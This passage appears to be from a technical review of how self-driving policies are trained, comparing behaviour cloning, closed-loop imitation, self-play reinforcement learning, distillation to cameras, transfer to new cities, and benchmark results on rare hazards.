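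A car is harder to train this way than a kart. The policy has to make its mistakes on the road, among other people, or in a simulator realistic enough for an expert's answers to apply to real driving. The expert also has to judge the right steering at each moment while the policy is driving, which is unnatural. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

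In a simulator, a computer program with access to the exact position of everything can replace the human expert. But the program may teach the policy to react to things the policy cannot detect. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the policy's input shows no reason for the stop. In a September 2026 talk summarised on KE:SAI's *Talks* page, Andreas Geiger described work that limits the program to what the policy can perceive and gives the policy more closely spaced target points. These changes sharply reduced traffic violations in simulation, with the same network design.

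### Inventing the mistakes

Another approach is to invent the mistakes instead of waiting for the policy to make them. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet*, using about 60 days of recorded driving. Their policy takes a top-down drawing of the scene from a separate perception system and outputs a path. With plain cloning alone, the car would get stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street or hit it.

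To make a recovery example, the researchers shift the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre forwards or backwards and up to half a metre sideways. They turn the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, then fit a smooth curve through the new midpoint and the original start and end. The second half of the curve shows the car returning to its lane. The researchers discard curves that are too sharp to drive, and give the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples so that the policy doesn't learn to swerve.

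Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or leave the road. The researchers keep these paths and add penalties for both, so the policy can learn from collisions that no human driver had. For a random half of the examples, they remove the imitation terms and train only on the remaining terms, which include these penalties. To keep the policy from copying the car's past movement, they hide that movement in half of the examples. Otherwise, they explain, the policy may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down.

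Bansal and colleagues tested recovery in 20 simulated cases in which the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The policy trained without altered paths never recovered. Adding only the altered paths let it recover in the 10 cases with lower starting speeds. The final policy, which was also trained with the penalties and sometimes without the imitation terms, recovered in all 20. In another 20 cases with a parked car, the final policy hit the car 10% of the time and the other versions hit it about half the time. Some of those cases began too fast for any driver to avoid the car. In open-loop tests, the final policy predicted recorded paths less accurately than plain cloning, though it drove far better.

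Invented recoveries have drawbacks too. They were easy to make because the policy worked from drawings, but with camera images, engineers also have to render what the car would have seen from its new position. A smooth curve back to the lane is only a guess at how a good driver would recover, and the surrounding traffic does not react to the altered path. The final policy drove a real car, but it could be too aggressive in unfamiliar situations. In two of 20 tests with a slow car ahead, it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues thought that rare and highly interactive situations might need reinforcement learning.

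Zhang and colleagues prove that deliberately adding random noise to an expert's actions during recording, and learning from the expert's corrections, can prevent errors from growing exponentially, with no need to consult the expert again. This works because the noise pushes the system in the directions in which a policy's own errors would grow. In one simulated robot task, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that keep consulting the expert. But someone has to drive while the noise is on, and although a few centimetres of sideways drift might be acceptable on a quiet road, a disturbance large enough to teach emergency recovery would not be.

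### Imitating in closed loop

Both altered recordings and noise require engineers to guess which mistakes the policy will make. Closed-loop imitation runs the policy in a simulator, where it makes its own mistakes, and uses human data to correct them. Karkus, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, note that this has become harder now that policies drive directly from sensor data, because the simulator must render images at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

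One version of adversarial imitation is model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL). When the simulated car drifts 20 cm to the right, the second network gives it a low score because people rarely drive there. MGAIL also uses a formula for how the car moves, so training can trace the low score back through the formula to the steering of a second earlier and adjust it. This gives the policy practice at recovering, without an expert's answers or a hand-designed reward.

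Training the two networks against each other can be unstable. The score also measures only how human the driving looks, so braking late may score well if human drivers often do it. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, MGAIL, the closed-loop imitation method, failed more often than BC-SAC in the hardest cases.

CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", is simpler. It starts with a cloned policy that chooses from a fixed set of small movements. At each step in a simulator, CAT-K takes the *K* movements that the policy considers most likely and carries out the one that ends nearest to the recorded position. The simulated car therefore makes mistakes typical of the policy but stays close to the human's path. At each position the car reaches, the policy learns which movement would bring the car nearest to the next recorded position. For example, if the car is 20 cm to the right of the recorded path,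 the policy learns to steer left.

Choosing the likely movement nearest to the recorded path matters when the road forks. If the policy could choose any likely movement, it might go left where the recorded driver went right. Training would then teach it to cut across to the other branch. CAT-K keeps to the recorded branch as long as one of the likely movements leads there.

This fine-tuning needs no expert, second network or reward, and a policy that works from positions needs only a simple simulator. But its corrections are useful only near the recording. If the car is already sliding towards a barrier, the nearest recorded position may not show what it should do. Like MGAIL, the method also has the usual limits of log replay when it trains among recorded traffic.

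### KE:SAI's recipe

In November 2026, KE:SAI released the imitation-only policy that beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Its training uses no closed-loop fine-tuning and focuses on preventing shortcuts. The training data is about 1,800 hours of public recordings, including roughly 1,650 hours from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from nuPlan and seven from AlpaSim's training scenes.

The policy has 68 million parameters. It receives the car's speed and two front-camera images, one current and one from a second earlier. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. Speed and target points are the two inputs that can lead the network to learn shortcuts, so KE:SAI adds them only after the network has learned to work without them.

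In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to interpret the images. It produces an overhead map of the surroundings and draws boxes around other road users. It doesn't plan a path yet, so it can't copy the car's speed.

The second stage, midtraining, adds a planner that takes the car's speed as input. The planner learns to reproduce human paths without target points, so at a fork it has to find the possible branches in the images. Because several branches may be correct, KE:SAI uses flow matching to avoid averaging them.

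KE:SAI adds target points only in the third stage, posttraining. It freezes the part of the network that interprets images, so learning to follow the points cannot damage it. Training also drops each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing in about 75% of examples (0.91³) and the planner still has to rely on the images. The planner learns to treat a target point as a hint about which branch to take. With the same amount of computation, this order worked better than providing target points from the start.

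Including the earlier camera image is a compromise, since a policy can use past images to copy its own speed. But with only one image, the planner cannot see how other vehicles are moving and has to rely more on its own speed. KE:SAI lists the earlier image as one of the four central elements of the recipe, along with the three stages, target-point dropout and flow matching.

The three stages together take less than a day on eight GPUs. KE:SAI has published the code, the trained policy and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. Other researchers can therefore check which parts of the training recipe matter, which they cannot do for Alpamayo 1 because NVIDIA has not released its recipe or all of its data.

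KE:SAI tested the same trained policy on six benchmarks, and it performed about as well as the best published policies that had learned only from human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning or adjustments for a particular benchmark. In AlpaSim, it beat both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, nearly 150 times as many as KE:SAI's policy, and learned from about 44 times as much driving. Alpamayo 1.5 is the same size as Alpamayo 1 and was also trained with reinforcement learning.

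This is good evidence that careful imitation can beat a much larger model that also learned from reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reward training, because the systems also differ in their data, networks and inputs. Training on AlpaSim scenes may also have helped KE:SAI's policy adapt to that simulator's images. The comparison does not include the newer 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super. Outside AlpaSim, KE:SAI compared its policy only with other imitators, so those results do not show how it would perform against policies with a reward stage.

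KE:SAI's policy did well in AlpaSim's closed-loop test even though it had never practised driving in closed loop. Compounding error may therefore be less of an obstacle than the worst-case bounds suggest, at least once training has dealt with shortcuts. Or the policy may stay so close to familiar driving that it seldom has to recover. Starting it off-centre and at an angle, as Bansal and colleagues did with theirs, would help show which explanation is right.

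## What happens when the simulator differs from the road

Reward training lets a policy practise correcting its own mistakes, but in a simulator with simplified tyres, artificial drivers, and exact information about where everything is. Distribution shift remains, now between the simulator and the road, and engineers call it the simulation gap. It consists mainly of differences in how the car responds to commands, how other people drive, and what the car can sense.

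### Vehicle physics

Reinforcement learning can exploit unrealistic physics in a simulator. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage, because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip. The researchers then added a limit, so that a car entering a bend too fast turns less sharply than the policy commanded and runs wide.

They then had to choose how much grip to simulate, and real roads vary. The usual answer is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new settings for each drive. If ξ stands for the settings and *p* for the distribution that engineers draw them from, training solves

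$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_\xi,\pi,\rho_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the earlier reinforcement-learning formula with an extra average over simulators. The policy has to drive reasonably well across the whole range of simulators, in the hope that the real car behaves like one of the simulated cars.

Engineers can hide the settings from the policy or include them in its input. Sisask and colleagues hide all of theirs except vehicle size. Wu and colleagues include theirs, and so does *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later system built on the same simulator.

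| Setting | Range | Used by | Does the policy receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre friction coefficient | 0.7 to 1.3 | Sisask and colleagues | No |
| Response to steering and acceleration commands | 0.9 to 1.1 times normal | Sisask and colleagues | No |
| Response to the same commands, top speed and maximum acceleration | 0.5 to 1.5 times normal | Wu and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues | Yes |
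| Vehicle size | Bicycle to bus | Sisask and colleagues | Yes |
| Vehicle size | 3.5 to 5.5 m long, 1.5 to 2.5 m wide | Xiong and colleagues | Yes |

When a car's settings are hidden from the policy, it tends to learn a driving style that works for every car in the range. A policy that receives the settings can adapt, such as by braking earlier in a sluggish car, but engineers then have to measure those settings on the real vehicle. Even a narrow range can matter. Without the hidden variation in steering and acceleration, Sisask and colleagues' policies made hardly any progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently from those in training.

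Friction is an example of the limits of randomisation. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend is √(μ*gr*), where μ is the friction coefficient, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *r* is the radius of the bend. For a 30-metre radius, the range in the table gives limits of 14 to 20 m/s. A policy that keeps sideways acceleration below 3 m/s² for comfort takes the bend at no more than 9.5 m/s, with plenty of grip to spare. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the limit is 5.4 m/s, so the same policy would slide off the road at 9.5 m/s. Engineers could extend the range down to 0.1, but a policy that cannot detect ice would then have to take every bend very slowly or sometimes slide.

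Randomisation also varies only what the simulator models. Multiplying the steering response by 1.2, for example, does not reproduce how a car leans on its suspension. Wu and colleagues call tyre friction, suspension and air resistance an open challenge that randomisation alone does not fully resolve.

Another approach uses a conventional controller to handle the differences. The policy drives a virtual car that obeys the simulator's physics, and the controller keeps the real car aligned with the virtual one. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a real vehicle stayed close to the virtual one without further training. In principle, the controller can then compensate for worn tyres or a wet road. But no controller can make the real car follow a virtual one round an icy bend at 9.5 m/s, so the policy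 still has to choose a feasible speed.

### The behaviour of other road users

Self-play can make a policy depend on the cooperation of its own copies. Sisask and colleagues found signs of this in CARLA, where a separate program drives the other cars. Their policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle despite an oncoming car. The policy's car and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither tried to clear the road. In about 11% of the 56 Waymax failures the researchers reviewed, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

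In another 20% of those failures, a vehicle appeared directly in front of the policy's car or inside it. This can happen in simulations based on recordings because some road users enter the recording late, when the policy's car may already be where they appear. A policy trained with such arrivals might learn to guard against cars that appear from nowhere.

Xiaomi's DriveRL therefore adds a road user that appears partway through a recording only if the policy's car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its recorded position and heading, and only if the added road user would not hit anyone. The drawback is that once the car has strayed further, DriveRL leaves these road users out, so the policy trains on unusual situations in lighter traffic.

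Designers can widen the range of simulated drivers, as GIGAFLOW does with random reward weights and TerraZero with rule-based cars. This covers differences such as caution, speed and willingness to brake, but not signals that the simulator leaves out. Xiong and colleagues represent road users as boxes, so their policy cannot learn what brake lights or a cyclist's hand signal mean. Recordings of real traffic contain these signals and people's responses to them, which gives imitation an advantage here.

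### From exact positions to camera images

Most self-play policies receive exact positions, whereas a real car has to estimate them and can't detect what is behind a wall. Sisask and colleagues call perfect observation a more fundamental limitation of their work than the driving errors they found, and say that training must include hidden objects and detection errors. TerraZero can add random noise to positions and drop some objects, but this option is off by default. These simulated errors may also be easier to handle than real ones, because a real detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing may keep missing that person for several seconds.

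One solution is to run the policy on the output of the car's own detection system. Another is distillation, which trains a second policy (the student) to drive like the first (the teacher) using camera images. For each moment of a recorded drive, researchers have both the images and a reconstruction of everyone's positions. The teacher produces a path or an action from the positions, and the student learns to produce the same output from the images. This training does not use the recorded driver's own path.

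Distillation is behaviour cloning with a reward-trained policy as the expert. Engineers use it mainly to avoid rendering camera images throughout reward training.

Xiaomi's student, DriveZero, uses four cameras and proposes 64 paths. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the teacher's path, so the others can cover different choices, which avoids the averaging problem at forks. Another part of the network learns to predict each proposal's NAVSIM score, and the car follows the one with the highest predicted score.

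*DriveZero* reports a NAVSIM score of 94.8 without human paths, the same as the human driver's. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the roughly 100,000 recorded ones raised the score to 95.3. The teacher, which receives exact positions, scored 95.8, so the move to cameras lowered the score only slightly. Despite the equal scores, the student makes more progress than the human driver and causes slightly more collisions.

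In a comparison using a smaller vision network, a student trained on the teacher's paths alone scored no better than one trained on human paths (93.61 against 93.92). But the teacher can also drive to other destinations, for example by turning left from a spot where the recorded driver went straight on. With these extra examples, the student scored 94.41.

DriveZero's student trains in open loop, so its errors can compound, as with any cloned policy. The simulated scenes seem to reduce this problem. On version 2 of NAVSIM, they lowered the first-stage score by 1.8 points but raised the second-stage score, which tests planning from displaced positions, by 8.3 points.

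*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* instead has the student practise in closed loop. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws a crude view from each car, with boxes for vehicles and pedestrians, flat strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. The student drives every vehicle from these pictures. From each state the student reaches, the teacher drives on in a parallel copy of the simulator, and the student learns to produce the resulting path. This is DAgger with a reward-trained policy as the expert and self-play traffic. In a test with a small network, this method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from the same pictures.

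The student then has to switch from crude drawings to real camera images. The researchers pair each camera image with a Gigapixel drawing of the same scene. They freeze the part of the network that plans and train the part that interprets images until a camera image produces nearly the same internal signals as its drawing.

They tested the result in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets and renders realistic camera views. Its score, out of 100, combines route completion with safety and comfort. The student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM and 50.1 on version 2 of NAVSIM, while the same network trained on human paths scored 35.7 and 48.3. But when the human-trained network also learned from simulated recovery scenes, it scored 38.1 on HUGSIM and 54.7 on NAVSIM, so self-play's advantage over imitation is doubtful when the imitating network has this extra training.

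A simpler version of the student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM with self-play practice, 30.1 when it practised controlling only one car, and 18.6 when behaviour cloning replaced practice. Without the matching of internal signals, the score fell to 18.5, about the same as without practice. Good driving in the simulator was therefore of little use until the network could connect it to realistic images.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars may try to hit the tested one, the human-trained network scored 32.5 and the self-play student scored 21.6. The researchers found that the human-trained network tended to outrun the attacking cars by driving fast, while the student yielded and got stuck. Across all scenes, the human-trained network's average collision speed was 5.3 m/s, compared with 1.9 m/s for the student.

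Xiong and colleagues distil the teacher's probabilities instead of a single path. Training minimises

$$\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_S(a\mid I)}$$

where π_T is the teacher, π_S the student, *s* the exact scene and *I* the camera image. Suppose the teacher brakes with probability 70% and holds its speed with probability 30%. A student that gives each 50% has a penalty of 0.08, while one that brakes only 5% of the time has a penalty of 1.5. A recording of a human driver would not show how close the decision was.

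The student also learns to treat two scenes as similar when the teacher does. After training on about 51 hours of nuPlan images, the student scored 0.490 on HUGSIM scenes from another dataset with different cameras and locations. The teacher, which received exact positions, scored 0.520.

Even with good cameras, a student learns to respond only to what its teacher responded to. The brake lights are visible in the images, but the teacher's driving doesn't depend on them. Like other simulated experts, the teacher may also react to things the student cannot see. HUGSIM's images are reconstructions, so even these closed-loop results don't cover real cameras in bad weather.

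### New cities and left-hand traffic

Imitation policies generally need recordings from a new city, because the road layout, local habits and sometimes the side people drive on are different there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites earlier work in which path errors and collisions rose substantially when researchers moved planners to a new city. It also cites Wayve, a self-driving company whose large models could drive in new cities that resembled their training data but needed local recordings where traffic was distinctly different. Developers can instead collect data from many places in advance, as NVIDIA has done in 25 countries.

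Wu and colleagues tested whether self-play avoids the problem. They trained five policies on different sets of maps: Waymo's, all four nuPlan cities, the three American nuPlan cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic CARLA towns. They tested each policy on Waymo's recordings and in every nuPlan city. The policies' average realism scores fell between 0.720 and 0.731, and their average safety scores between 0.722 and 0.740. No policy did consistently better on the maps it was trained on.

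The policy trained on American cities had never driven on the left, yet its realism score in Singapore was 0.747, against 0.748 for the policy whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues conclude that the American-trained policy follows the local lanes instead of a fixed side of the road. TerraZero's map makes this easier because it marks each lane's direction of travel. A real car would need a map that does the same, or would have to work out the direction from road markings and traffic. Each result comes from only about 100 scenes, and in the safety test the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

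*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* found that self-play transfers less well. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from drivers in one city. It then generates traffic on the new city's map, using only rough information such as speed limits and traffic density, and trains the policy there by self-play. The reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A human anchor keeps the policy close to the original drivers' behaviour.

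The main experiment moved a policy from Boston to Singapore. Success means reaching a goal within a nine-second scene.

| Policy | Data from Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | None | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 3,200 recorded scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, in the policy's coarse actions | – | 88% | 0.806 |

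Most of NOMAD's gain came from staying on the road. In Singapore, the policy cloned in Boston left the road in 36% of scenes, compared with 0.9% for NOMAD, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the reverse experiment, a car running a policy cloned in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. With NOMAD, the same car moved to the right-hand side.

The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage, because 3,200 nine-second scenes amount to only eight hours of driving. Every moving vehicle in these tests also ran the policy being evaluated, so the success rates do not show how it would cope with Singapore's drivers. Still, adding the 3,200 local recordings to NOMAD's training improved the results only modestly, so the map seems to provide most of what a policy needs to stay on the road and reach its goal.

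Self-play in Boston alone helped much less in Singapore, which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results. Their policy was also trained in a single city, Las Vegas, and transferred well. However, it trained on far more scenes, with randomised vehicles and a reward for following the lane, while NOMAD's reward has no lane term. The tests differ too, since Wu and colleagues' realism and safety scores do not measure whether the car reached its goal. Self-play can apparently carry over to a new city if training is varied enough, but training on the new city's map is the safer choice when one exists.

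Neither method learns local driving customs from a map. NOMAD's human anchor preserves driving habits from the original city, while cars trained by self-play without the anchor reached nearly every goal but drove less like people. A car new to Pittsburgh would still need recordings of local drivers, or a handwritten rule, to know who goes first at a left turn there.

### Tests on real roads

Few road tests of reward-trained policies have been published. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that earlier policies transferred from simulation often handled special tasks, such as parking or drifting, or needed further training in the real world. Its policy was trained in the CARLA simulator with guidance from a vision-language model, then drove a full-size vehicle without real-world training.

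In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) deployed a reward-trained policy on unstructured terrain. In simulation, the policy receives a labelled overhead view. On the vehicle, a perception network produces the same kind of view from cameras and a laser scanner. The vehicle also uses trajectory alignment, so the method addresses differences in both sensing and physics. Tests on terrain without lanes or traffic provide little evidence of how a policy would behave among human drivers.

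Xiaomi tested the self-play version of DriveRL on a car in the city, where it drove in dense traffic using the car's own object detection, mapping and navigation. To prepare the policy for detection errors, Xiaomi mixed recorded output from these systems into the training data and randomised the simulator extensively. The camera-only student with the high NAVSIM scores did not drive the car, so the test is evidence for self-play with onboard detection and not for distillation. The drive shows that such a policy can handle busy traffic at least some of the time. *DriveZero* does not report the distance driven or the number of times a person had to take over, so we cannot estimate from the drive how often the policy would crash.

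Wu and colleagues list road trials as future work. Sisask and colleagues hope to drive in Tartu, the Estonian city whose map they trained on, but think their policies still collide and leave the road too often.

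## Evidence on rare and dangerous situations

Road tests reveal little about emergencies, because a test car can drive for years without encountering a particular kind. Suppose a car encounters a mattress falling off the van ahead once every million miles. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives an average of about 500,000 miles between crashes for conventional cars, so this would be about half as common as a crash. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years.

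### How few examples a fleet records

A fleet of 1,000 recording cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would encounter the mattress every ten days, or about 36 times a year. If half of the cars are too far back to need an emergency response, and a third of the remaining 18 drivers brake too late or swerve without looking, only 12 recordings show a good response. Those 12 vary in speed, weather, light and whether there is a car in the next lane, so perhaps two or three show what to do on a wet road at night.

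The datasets behind most published research are smaller than that. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's imitation study would contain five or six falling mattresses. At the same average speed, nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving would cover about 16,000 miles, and the chance of finding a falling mattress in them is about 1 in 60.

Hazards this rare matter mainly because there may be many kinds of them. If there are 1,000 kinds, each as rare as the mattress, a car encounters one every 1,000 miles on average, but after a year the fleet still has only a dozen good examples of each.

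Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that ordinary driving also drowns out the few rare examples there are. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate which way to adjust the network's parameters. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples contain anything useful about avoiding a crash. The others cancel out on average but still add noise. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate satisfies

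$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{all examples}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\text{critical examples only}}$$

If one example in a million is critical, ignoring the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million. Getting the same reduction by collecting more data would take a million times as much data. This assumes that ordinary examples change the parameters about as much as critical ones do. The assumption is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, so the benefit is probably smaller later.

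The theorem covers both imitation and reinforcement learning, so simulation alone doesn't solve the problem. If mattresses fell as rarely in GIGAFLOW as on real roads, its billion miles of training would contain only about 1,000 of them. But designers of a simulator can make mattresses fall as often as they like. They can also concentrate training on informative moments. GIGAFLOW discards steps that went as expected, and TerraZero trains more often on stretches whose outcomes differed more from the critic's predictions. Developers of an imitation policy can also train it more often on the rare recordings, but it would still see only the same 12 mattresses.

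In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) add that a policy needs near misses as well as crashes, because it learns from the difference between the two. Learning gets harder as the policy improves, since a safer policy produces fewer of these critical events.

### Scores on ordinary and rare-case benchmarks

InterPlan is the main public test of planners in rare situations. Before building it, Hallgarten and colleagues looked for hard cases in the ordinary val14 scenes by running PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner by Dauner and colleagues. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths along its lane, forecasts the outcome of each and follows the best. It scored below 60% in 51 scenes. The simulator caused the low score in 28 of these, for example by starting the car too close to an obstacle or having a simulated driver run a red light. Another 13 low scores came from basic errors,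 such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the 51 scenes required the car to negotiate a lane change.

The table compares planners on val14 and on InterPlan's 80 altered scenes. Most of the scores come from Wu and colleagues. The val14 score for plain PPO comes from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026). They trained a policy by self-play with a reward that covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. SPDM is a variant of PDM-Closed that can consider more candidate paths.

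| Planner | Type | val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 53.05 | 4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| Plain PPO | Reward | 67.24 | 42.1 |
| TerraZero | Reward | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| PDM-Closed | Handwritten rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Handwritten rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Handwritten rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |

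Of the purely imitative planners that Wu and colleagues list, FlowDrive scores highest on both val14 and InterPlan. The reward-trained planners in their val14 table score from 84.46 (PlannerRFT, a fine-tuned imitator) to 94.19 (TerraZero). On InterPlan, TerraZero scores nearly twice as high as FlowDrive. From these scores alone, learning from reward appears to work better in ordinary driving (val14) and much better in rare situations (InterPlan).

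The other rows complicate this explanation. Plain PPO does worse than most imitation planners on val14, and on InterPlan it only ties with PDM-Closed, which uses no learning. The two planners fail in different ways. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it never reached the target lane in the 30 lane-change scenes. It still scored 62 in those scenes because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and they account for 23 of its 42 points. Plain PPO made much more progress along its route, scoring 70 to PDM-Closed's 45, but it scored only 11 for comfort and 61 for keeping to the correct direction of travel, compared with 94 and 100 for PDM-Closed.

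SPDM gained nearly 22 points on InterPlan by using 60 candidate paths instead of 15, again without learning. TerraZero scores about 7 points higher than SPDM, a lead equivalent to about six scenes at 1.25 points each.

TerraZero had also trained on generated hazards much like InterPlan's, though not on the test scenes themselves. Wu and colleagues credit this training for the high score, since the network is small, with about 3.5 million parameters. Hallgarten and colleagues meant InterPlan to test planners that had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving, as the imitation planners in their comparison had.

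The choice of training scenes may therefore matter more than the choice between imitation and reward. Plain PPO and TerraZero both learned by self-play, yet they are 29 points apart on InterPlan, while plain PPO is only 5 points ahead of FlowDrive. The two self-play policies also differ in their rewards and the traffic around them, so the 29-point gap can't be attributed to the hazards alone. Training TerraZero without the hazards would show how much they contribute.

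Even so, reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it can train a policy in generated scenes without recordings of humans driving through them. Imitation learning needs those recordings, which InterPlan's altered scenes lack.

Newer imitation planners may also have closed much of the gap. On a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scores 71.31, while the imitation planners Flow Planner and G2DP score 61.82 and 61.74. Flow Planner scores 83.31 on val14, the ordinary test, so its score drops by about 21 points on the rare scenes, compared with about 23 for TerraZero. On these figures, imitation planners' scores fall no more than reward-trained planners' scores in unusual situations. But Wu and colleagues list no imitation planner with scores on both InterPlan sets, so the larger set may be easier for that kind of planner.

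TerraZero also has room to improve on the larger set. It scores 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.0 on val14, so these collisions are roughly four or five times as common. Its weakest result is 67.1 for progress, so it often fails to get past the obstacle promptly.

### Driving among unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues suspected that the simulated traffic in val14 and InterPlan makes both tests too easy. Most of the simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is cooperative and uniform, and reward-trained planners have often learned in the same kind of traffic. The researchers built a new test, BehaviorBench, in which the traffic can behave in eight different ways.

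They scored recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for interactivity. The score rises with the number of road users whose paths cross the car's, the number nearby, the time spent within three seconds of a collision, and how much the human driver had to steer and change speed. It is halved if the route needs no turn or lane change. The 1,000 highest-scoring recordings form one test set, Interactive1k, and 1,000 random recordings form another, Random1k.

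The tested planner controls one car. The other cars follow IDM, repeat their recorded movements, or run one of several learned policies, including aggressive and cautious ones. The planner scores zero unless it reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. If it succeeds, the score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane.

The imitation planner is SMART, a million-parameter model trained by behaviour cloning. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed until all its candidate paths score zero, then tests plain PPO's preferred actions in a one-second forecast and takes the best. The table gives scores out of 100 on Interactive1k.

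| Planner | Among PPO cars | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 59.53 | 46.69 | 48.50 | 38.81 |
| SMART | 33.29 | 27.72 | 36.20 | 37.65 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.06 | 23.99 | 30.43 | 20.60 |
| Hybrid | 59.37 | 48.49 | 54.09 | 41.66 |

Plain PPO beats SMART and PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how the other cars are controlled. It leads SMART by 26 points when the other cars run its own policy and by only one point when they are replayed. Its at-fault collision rate is lowest among cars running its own policy and highest among replayed cars. SMART is also a weak representative of imitation, because its developers designed it to predict traffic and it is tiny by current standards.

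More self-play did not solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at different points during 100 billion training steps. The policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself at any stage, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and did not steadily fall. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap. GIGAFLOW trained for ten times as many steps, but Distelzweig and colleagues attribute its robustness to the random reward weights of its simulated drivers.

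The ranking changes in ordinary traffic. On Random1k, PDM-Closed beats plain PPO in all eight kinds of traffic, scoring 57 to 67 against 53 to 64, and SMART comes last. Plain PPO drives assertively, which gets it through busy junctions but brings no benefit on quiet roads.

When the researchers tested three versions of a reward-trained policy among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the aggressive version crashed most often, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself cause a collision.

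Success in one kind of difficult scene may not carry over to another. On Interactive1k the hybrid scores about twice as high as PDM-Closed, but on InterPlan it scores 43.24 to PDM-Closed's 41.68, a difference of little more than one scene. Interactive1k consists of busy scenes that human drivers got through, with no traffic lights or stop signs. It tests negotiation well but contains few true emergencies.

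### Copying a program that can handle hazards

Generated hazards can also train an imitation policy if something demonstrates how to handle them. In *LEAD*, a rule-based program demonstrates driving in the CARLA simulator, where the test routes include staged hazards. A policy called TFv6 learns to copy the program's driving from camera, laser and radar data.

The researchers made the program easier to copy. It now ignores what the policy's cameras could not see, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at unprotected turns. They tested this on 36 routes of about 2 km each. The score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each violation. With the same policy and the same amount of data, the new demonstrations raised the score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. Changes to how the network uses the planned route raised it to 42.1. With 73 hours of driving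 instead of 40, and more sensors, the policy reached 62, compared with 73 for the program itself.

On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, TFv6 scores 95 and the program scores 97. The gap is wider in the share of routes completed without a violation, which is 87% for TFv6 and 97% for the program. TFv6 therefore fails about four times as often.

TFv6 does much worse in a town it did not train on. The Town13 test has 20 routes averaging 12.4 km, each with about 100 staged situations of 38 types. TFv6 scores 4.04 out of 100 there, compared with 14.65 when its training includes the town. An earlier version of the rule-based program scores 58.50. A policy that handled 98% of situations correctly would get through 100 of them without a mistake only 13% of the time, but the rule-based program drove the same routes, so their length does not explain the whole gap. *LEAD* attributes much of the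 policy's remaining shortfall to behaviour cloning, mainly compounding error and an inability to recover after leaving the route, and suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

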